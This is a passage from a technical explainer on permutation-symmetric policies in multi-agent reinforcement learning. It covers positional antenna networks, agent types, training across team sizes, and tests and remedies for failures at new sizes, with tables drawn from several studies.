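None of these tests renumbers separate devices. The four-legged robot comes closest, because its symmetry renumbers the legs in a circle. This renumbering leaves the torso's readings unchanged, so the symmetry can hold only approximately.

The state in the grid world contains only the positions of the agent and the goal, so the obstacles are as hidden as the worn bearing. The ordinary networks can learn where the obstacles are because the layout never changes. They could learn about the two machines in the same way if A always came first in the list. If the software lists the machines in a varying order, the unconstrained model gets the same input with both outcomes and predicts the same average as the symmetric model, so the gate stays at 0. A fixed order also means a fixed number of slots, so the ordinary half of the system can't accept a third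 machine.

### Antennas whose positions matter

Devices that look interchangeable may differ in position, which a designer often knows. *Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a base station with many antennas that measures its users' channels through noise. If the station knew the channels exactly, the antennas would be interchangeable. With noisy measurements, the best decision also depends on the statistics behind them, which can differ between antennas.

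Their smallest example has two sensors. Each reading is a true value plus noise, and the true values average zero but have different variances. The best estimate multiplies each reading by σ²/(σ² + noise variance), where σ² is the variance of that sensor's true value. With variances of 9 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so readings of 4 and 2 give estimates of 3.6 and 1.0. If the readings are swapped, the estimates are 1.8 and 2.0, whereas an equivariant rule would give 1.0 and 3.6. The best single factor for both sensors is 0.83, and its total squared error is 1.67, compared with 1.4 for separate factors.

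Antennas in a row are not interchangeable, because neighbours receive similar signals. Antenna 4's reading is a better guide to antenna 5's channel than antenna 16's reading is. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best policy is then not equivariant to permutations of the antennas. It is still equivariant to permutations of the users if their channels are independent and have the same distribution.

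Their network therefore keeps ordinary attention across users but uses position across antennas. For one user and a straight row of antennas, a simplified layer is

hₙ′ = f(hₙ, Σₘ w(n − m) · hₘ).

The small network w sets how much antenna m contributes to antenna n. Its input lists the phase shifts between the two antennas for signals arriving from 128 angles, and these shifts depend only on how far apart the antennas are. All pairs share w, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of antennas. The layer is equivariant again if the positions are reordered along with the readings.

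After training, the first layer gave most weight to nearby antennas, while the last layer weighted all the other antennas about equally. Position seems to matter for cleaning up the noisy readings, and the transmission decision that follows is close to symmetric.

To measure how much performance drops at a new size, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to choose transmissions for four users with 16 antennas, then changed the number of antennas without retraining. The table compares their data rates with those of a positional network trained at each size.

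| Antennas | Positional network | Network symmetric in antennas | Transformer with list positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.1% | 85.8% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 91.9% | 91.1% | 87.2% |
| 16 (training size) | 100% | 95.1% | 91.2% |
| 32 | 93.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The positional network, trained on 16 antennas, loses about 7% with 32 or 64 antennas and 14% with four. It stays ahead of the symmetric network, but its lead shrinks from 4.9 points at 16 antennas to 2.0 at 64 and 0.3 at four. One possible reason is that it never processed a pair of antennas more than 15 places apart during training.

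Changing the number of users reduced performance less over the range they tested. A network trained with eight users kept 98.1% of the reference rate with 12 and 90.3% with four. They didn't double the number of users, so the results don't show whether the network generalizes better to new users than to new antennas. They trained all the networks directly on the formula for the data rate, without reinforcement learning.

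### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the designer needs | When a new machine joins |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing feature | A measurement of the difference | Works if the measurement is in a familiar range |
| Keep symmetry within types | Each machine's type | Works if the type is familiar |
| Learn where symmetry fails | A fixed list order | The ordinary half has no slot for it |
| Give each machine an identifier | A permanent index | The index is unfamiliar |
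| Train separate policies | Enough data for every machine | It has no policy |

Adding the distinguishing feature to the policy's input makes the symmetry hold. With a bearing-wear reading for each machine, one rule can run the good machines and leave the worn ones off, however many there are. The form of the feature also matters. In a second version of the sorting task, Wang and colleagues coloured the two sides of the workspace so that the robot could tell left from right only by distinguishing odd-numbered shades of grey from even-numbered ones. The mirror-symmetric policy succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%. A serial number whose last digit encodes the hardware version would be similarly hard to interpret, so the version should be a separate input.

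If no sensor can measure the difference, a policy with memory may infer it. The controller can run one machine, chosen at random, and see whether it earns 1 or −1. The trial earns 0 on average, and afterwards the controller earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 its expected return is 99 instead of 100. Running both machines at once earns 0 and doesn't show which one is better unless the plant records each machine's earnings separately.

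**Keeping symmetry within types** suits differences that fall into a few known groups, such as hardware versions. The policy pools each type separately. With two types, the output for machine i is

yᵢ = ρ(xᵢ, typeᵢ, Σ_{type 1} φ₁(xⱼ), Σ_{type 2} φ₂(xⱼ)).

Each extra type reduces the saving in training data. Splitting the ten machines counted earlier into two types of five raises the number of unlabelled states from 1,001 to 126 · 126 = 15,876, still 615 times fewer than the labelled states.

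*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines agent types exactly. Two agents have the same type if the agents can be renumbered so that these two swap places, with matching changes to states, actions and observations, and every possible policy keeps its value under the new numbering. Agents that share a reward can still have different types. For example, if two agents both receive a reward equal to agent 1's action, they have different types because only agent 1's choice affects the reward.

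This definition is less strict than requiring rewards, transitions and observations to match individually. Wang and Lawry construct a two-step game in which swapping the agents changes some transition probabilities without changing the value of any policy. A mismatch in any of the three therefore doesn't prove that two devices need different treatment.

Devices of the same type also aren't always freely interchangeable. Suppose machine 1 feeds machine 2, which feeds machine 3, which feeds machine 1. Moving every machine one place along the loop changes nothing, so all three have the same type, but swapping only machines 1 and 2 reverses the flow. A policy that, for each machine, pools the other two without regard to order would ignore which one is upstream, so it also needs the connections as input.

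Dropping the symmetry lets each machine have its own policy. Zhong and colleagues report that their algorithms, which train separate policies, outperformed the standard versions by more as the agents became more different. On StarCraft, where the agents are mostly alike, two of the algorithms matched or beat the standard methods. But the algorithms also changed how training works, so the gains can't all be attributed to separate policies.

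The change was necessary because separate policies can undermine one another when they update together. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents earn 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both play 0, and −1 if both play 1. If both mostly play 0, each does better by switching to 1, but if both switch at once, they earn −1. Zhong and colleagues update the agents in turn, so the second adapts to the first one's switch and keeps playing 0.

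**Identifiers** let a shared network learn to run device A and leave device B off, and they can also break ties. Zhong and colleagues warn that interference still occurs in such a network when agents have different abilities and goals, because they all share the same weights.

An identifier also ties what the network has learned to one particular machine. If the plant replaces B's bearing, the policy keeps leaving B off until it is retrained. If machine C arrives, its index gives the network no information about its condition. Marking only the type avoids this. Several of the markings Terry and colleagues tested on game screens show just an agent's type, such as knight or archer, so a new archer would carry a marking the network has already seen in training.

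## Training on several set sizes and testing the result

A policy that ignores labels and accepts any number of devices still learns only from the set sizes it is trained on. The designer has to choose those sizes and then test how well the trained policy works at others.

### Training on one size

Training on one size is enough if the network's output changes with the number of devices in the same way as the right action, or if each device's situation looks the same in a larger group. Drones that respond only to nearby drones can meet the second condition. In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026), a policy learned to reconnect damaged swarms of 20 drones, then ran without retraining on swarms of up to 500. Each drone's network reads a bounded group of neighbours, so its input is similar in small and large swarms. *Predictive Lightweight MARL for Resilient Coverage in Sparse-Signaling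 Aerial Networks* (2026) reports moving from 4 drones to 20, with more groups of users for the extra drones and 60 users in every group. That result doesn't show what would happen if 20 drones had to serve one crowded area.

Smaller changes in size have also worked without extra training. Zhou and colleagues trained a robot arm on three cubes, and it could rearrange up to six. Patil and colleagues trained their random-rank network on teams of four, and it worked on teams of two to eight.

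Training on a small team can even work better than training on a larger one. In *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025), a policy trained with four robots outperformed two older algorithms on teams of three, five and six, although the older algorithms had trained at each of those sizes. This is mostly a comparison of network designs, but the new method also did worse when it trained from scratch on a larger team than when it reused the small-team policy, probably because the larger team was harder to learn from.

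### Training on a range of sizes

In *TeamHOI*, Lionar and Lee (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk to a table, lift it together and carry it to a target. Every humanoid runs the same policy, which uses attention to process information about any number of teammates. The final stage of training mixed team sizes from two to eight. For comparison, Lionar and Lee adapted an earlier method and trained it on a single team size. The results table gives the percentage of attempts in which the humanoids got the table to its target.

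| Final training on | 2 humanoids | 4 humanoids | 8 humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of 2 (earlier method) | 97.5 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Teams of 4 (earlier method) | 95.5 | 94.5 | 61.5 |
| Teams of 8 (earlier method) | 29.4 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| Teams of 2 to 8 (TeamHOI) | 99.1 | 99.2 | 97.5 |

The gap between TeamHOI and the earlier method has several causes, including that the earlier method's policy doesn't observe teammates. Differences between versions of the earlier method are easier to interpret. Its eight-humanoid version started from the four-humanoid policy and trained for five more days on teams of eight only. This training overwrote skills that had worked for smaller teams, and the success rate with two humanoids fell from 96% to 29%.

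Mixing sizes creates a scaling problem, because larger teams can produce larger rewards. Policy-gradient methods usually rescale the advantages (how much better each action was than average) to a standard deviation of 1 across the whole batch. Suppose half the batch comes from small teams with advantages of ±5 and half from large teams with advantages of ±50. The pooled standard deviation is 35.5, so the small teams' advantages shrink to ±0.14 and the large teams' shrink to ±1.41, giving the small teams a tenth as much influence on the update as the large teams. Lionar and Lee rescale each team size separately, which makes both sets of advantages ±1. This raised the reward in their training runs.

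Their simulator requires the same number of humanoids in every parallel copy of the scene, so they parked the surplus ones on a platform above the table and excluded them from observations, rewards and updates.

### How far apart the sizes should be

A bound from Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, helps with spacing. Treat each set size as a separate task. Assume that moving any policy from one task to another changes its return by at most L times the distance d between the tasks, and that the trained policy is within ε of the best return on every training task. For a new task whose nearest training task lies at distance d, the shortfall from the best return is at most

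ε + 2Ld.

One Ld bounds how much performance the trained policy may lose when it moves to the new task. The other bounds how much better the new task's best policy may do there than on the training task.

The distance between two set sizes should measure how much the task changes, which can differ greatly from the change in the number of devices. In the tower example, the right split depends on the budget per user. Going from 2 users to 4 lowers that budget from 5 units to 2.5, while going from 20 to 22 lowers it only from 0.5 to about 0.45. Training sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 therefore cover the range better than five evenly spaced sizes would.

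Hidaoui and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks improves performance on unseen ones, using logged data from four families of multi-agent tasks, including warehouse robots and small battles. Their models choose the agents' actions one after another. They trained each model on one to ten tasks, then ran it on unseen tasks without further training. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the score on unseen tasks by 5.4 for the warehouse, 1.3 for a foraging game, 2.9 for a routing puzzle and 3.2 for the battles, an average of 3.2.

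Those multiples are so large partly because models trained on one task did badly on others. The tasks differ in layout and difficulty as well as in the number of agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does suggest that it's better to spread a fixed amount of data over more tasks. In the warehouse, recording more steps from the same tasks improved the score on those tasks, but the score on unseen tasks levelled off. Adding tasks helped more, and so did enlarging the network from 116,000 weights to 6.2 million.

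The training recipe also applies to a mixture of sizes. Every task supplies an equal share of each batch, the program shuffles the order of the agents at every update, and a mask removes absent agents from the loss.

### Small to large, or large to small

A curriculum is a planned sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. *From Few to More* (2019) applied this to teams, starting with few agents and adding more. TeamHOI also used a curriculum, training on teams of one to four for a day and a half, then two to four for five days, then two to eight for three days, because training with eight humanoids from the start would have been too slow.

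Adding agents can make a task easier. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, give the example of agents trying to cover a fixed set of landmarks. If an agent moving at random covers a given landmark 10% of the time, three such agents leave it uncovered 73% of the time (0.9³), but thirty do so only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Starting with many agents makes the reward easy to find, but the policy learns little because almost any behaviour succeeds.

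One method picks team sizes automatically. Until the average return reaches a set threshold, it favours the sizes where the critic's predictions are most wrong, on the assumption that the policy is still changing there. It then shifts towards the target size while keeping the return above the threshold. On three tasks with rare rewards, it beat both fixed schedules that added agents and fixed schedules that removed them. One risk is that the critic's error also stays high where rewards are noisy. The method also aims at one target size. A policy that has to serve several sizes should keep all of them in its final stage of training, as TeamHOI's did.

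### Re-indexing the inputs

The cheapest test needs no simulator. The tester takes a recorded state x, re-indexes it, runs the policy, puts the outputs back in the original order and records

max over σ of ‖σ⁻¹·f(σ·x) − f(x)‖.

With six entities, the tester can try all 720 orderings. With more, a few hundred random orderings and the reversed list are enough. If the network is exactly symmetric, the only discrepancy between orderings is rounding error, about one part in a million in single-precision arithmetic. The largest discrepancy matters more than the average because some faults appear only in rare states, such as when two entities tie and a sorting step falls back on list order.

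For a policy that picks from a list of actions, Thakur and Singhal also count how often reordering the inputs changes the preferred action. This can happen more often even when the network's scores change less. In their four-robot test, a very weak penalty on order dependence cut the squared change in scores from 0.063 to 0.022, but the share of changed actions rose from 33% to 37%. If the two best actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them.

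In that test, stronger penalties caused a collapse in which every robot took the same action, and neither measure detects this. The tester should therefore also record how many different actions the team takes.

### Sweeping sizes and comparing with retrained policies

The tester then runs the policy at sizes used in training, sizes within the training range that training skipped, and sizes outside that range. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests different numbers of agents this way and separately varies the agents' abilities, such as speed or sensor range.

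If a policy's score falls as the set grows, either the policy transfers badly or the larger task is harder for any policy. Telling these apart requires a policy trained at each new size. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication*, made this comparison in a game where agents collect objects on a grid. They trained four agents, each with its own policy, then copied one of the four policies to every member of a team of three, four or five. The table gives the reward averaged over the four choices of policy.

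| Agents | Copied policy | Policies trained at that size | Difference | Training episodes at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 116.1 | 103.1 | +12.6% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 131.5 | 141.5 | −7.1% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 140.3 | 145.6 | −3.6% | 50,000 |

The team size didn't change at four agents, so the 7% loss there comes from replacing four specialised policies with one. Without that row, a reader might attribute the 4% loss at five agents to the new size. The gain at three agents is partly due to training time, since the copied policy trained for 30,000 episodes and the policies it was compared with trained for 10,000. A fair comparison would train both for the same number of episodes, or train each until its score stops improving.

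The researchers also used the best of the four policies as a starting point for more training. For teams of five, 5,000 further episodes gave a reward 2.5% higher than 50,000 episodes from scratch. They describe this as a 90% saving in training, which is right for an operator who already has the four-agent policy. Counting the 30,000 episodes that produced that policy, the saving is 30%. The reward was also lower after 50,000 further episodes than after 20,000, so it is useful to keep checkpoints. For teams of six and eight, they only mapped where the agents collected objects. The agents kept to their assigned regions, but the maps don't show how much the copying reduced the reward.

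In their review of adaptable multi-agent learning, Hu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what changed, when it changed, what adaptation they allowed and what counts as success. By that standard, a results table should have separate columns for scores with no further training, some further training and full retraining.

### Adding an exact twin

Duplicating one entity in the set changes its size but leaves little doubt about the right answer. For the tower, adding a copy of the third user revealed the error in the averaging version of the power rule, which allocated 13.3 units instead of 10.

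If two agents with identical inputs get different outputs, the policy depends on labels or on random numbers. If they get the same output and the score drops sharply, the task needs them to act differently, as with two transmitters that interfere with each other.

### Varying number and density separately

Suppose a policy is trained on 10 devices in one square kilometre. Testing it on 40 devices in the same area changes both the number of devices and their density. Two more tests separate the effects. One puts 40 devices in four square kilometres, which keeps the density the same as in training, and the other puts 10 devices in a quarter of a square kilometre, which keeps the number the same. If the score falls only where the density rises, the remedy is to train at higher densities, because training on larger groups at the same density won't help.

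Lionar and Lee trained a policy on teams of two to eight humanoids, then tested it with teams of 12 and 16 on tables larger than any in training. The last column gives the length of table edge available to each humanoid, calculated from the tables' dimensions.

| Humanoids | Table reached target | Share of carrying time with every humanoid holding on | Edge per humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 0.94–1.10 m |
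| 12 | 80.6% | 58.2% | 0.63–0.73 m |
| 16 | 74.5% | 15.1% | 0.47–0.55 m |

Judged by success alone, the policy transferred well to twice its largest training size. But with 16 humanoids, the whole team held the table only 15% of the time, so often only some of them were carrying it. The training reward encouraged each humanoid to keep its hands 0.4 to 0.6 metres apart, which takes up nearly all of its share of the table's edge when there are 16. Lionar and Lee attribute the drop to crowding and to a policy that hasn't learned to fit into tight gaps. Retraining the policy with 16 humanoids, or testing 16 around a table twice as long, would show how much each cause contributes.

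### Diagnosing a failure at 12 and 24 agents

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) examines several possible causes of a failure of this kind. In its game, one unit of a resource becomes available at each of 100 steps, and each agent either claims it or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit. Several claimers split 1 − c, where c is the fraction the contest wastes. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least. Some agents are defectors that claim selfishly, and the others share a permutation-equivariant attention policy that takes every agent's record of claims and winnings as input.

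The score for a lone defector is ρ = N × (its share of everything delivered), where N is the number of agents. It is 1 if the defector gets a fair share and N if it takes everything. The policy was trained with six agents and up to two defectors. With 24 agents, ρ was 1.85 when contests wasted 30% of the unit and 8.8 when they wasted 90%.

To test whether training on a single team size was the problem, Savcı trained another policy on teams of 4, 6, 8 and 12 agents, with the same total number of training steps. At 24 agents, this policy did better than the six-agent one only at the lowest waste level, and at 90% waste both scored 4.5. The six-agent policy had scored 8.8 in the main test at the same size and waste, so results vary a good deal between runs, and the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

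Savcı next tested the scale of the inputs, which changes with team size. Replacing the raw totals with shares and standardised differences left ρ at 9.2. The attention weights also stayed as sharp, in proportion, as they were with six agents, so attention did not seem to have spread out over the larger team.

The number of defectors did matter. When Savcı kept one defector in every six agents, ρ at 90% waste fell from 2.5 with six agents to 1.5 with 48. With a lone defector, it rose to 20.2 at 48 agents. A ρ of 2.5 among six agents and a ρ of 20.2 among 48 both mean that the defector took 42% of the resource. Its fair share had fallen from a sixth to a forty-eighth, but the team's response had not adjusted to the smaller share.

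Savcı's explanation is that a lone defector becomes harder to detect as the team grows. Suppose cooperators claim 10% of the time and the defector always claims. The average claim rate is 25% with six agents but 11.9% with 48, barely above the 10% of a team without a defector. The maximum is 100% in both cases. Attention has the same weakness as the average, because each agent's weight shrinks as 1/N even if the weights stay equally sharp in proportion. In that sense, dilution was part of the cause. With 48 agents, the cooperators claimed almost nothing for about the first 30 steps, while the defector collected whole units.

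Savcı then added a branch that takes a maximum over the agents and an input recording which agents claimed at the previous step. Together they cut ρ from 8.9 to 4.6 with 24 agents and from 20.2 to 6.9 with 48. The new input alone didn't help, because the averaging still diluted it.

The rest comes from the game. If detection takes L of the T steps, the defector collects L whole units, and every contested step after that delivers only 1 − c. This gives roughly

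ρ ≈ N · L / (L + (T − L)(1 − c)).

With 48 agents and 90% waste, the formula gives 4.4 for a delay of one step, and the measured 6.9 corresponds to a delay of less than two steps. The formula is crude, since it gives 39 for a 30-step delay, about twice what Savcı measured for the original policy. But it shows why better detection can't bring ρ down to 1 in a large team when contesting the defector destroys most of the resource. A central allocator that always gives the unit to whoever has least avoids the problem, though it takes the decision away from the agents.

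### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs change when the tester re-indexes the inputs | Identity or position markers, fixed slots, ties in sorting, or memory that stays with the slot | Remove the markers or replace the layer; move memory with its entity |
| Re-indexing changes nothing, but all entities take the same action | A penalty on order dependence has made the outputs uniform | Drop the penalty and build the symmetry into the network |
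| The total exceeds the budget as the set grows | The output layer doesn't follow the task's scaling law | Normalise the outputs to the budget |
| The total is right but the split is poor at new sizes | The network has no input for the budget per entity | Add it, and train on a range of values |
| The score falls in crowded areas but not in larger ones | Training covered too few densities | Train on a range of densities |
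| The score falls at a new size, and a retrained policy's score falls too | The task itself is harder or has reached a physical limit | Change the task or the equipment |
| The policy loses old sizes as it learns new ones | The last stage of training used only the new size | Keep every size in the mixture |
| Training improves large groups and neglects small ones | Larger rewards dominate the updates | Rescale advantages separately for each size |
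| Exact twins collide or duplicate each other's work | The task needs identical entities to act differently | Use random numbers, or let entities act in sequence |
| One device does badly wherever it appears in the list | A difference missing from its features | Measure the difference and add it |
| The policy reacts late to one important entity in a large group | Averaging dilutes the evidence | Add a maximum alongside the average |
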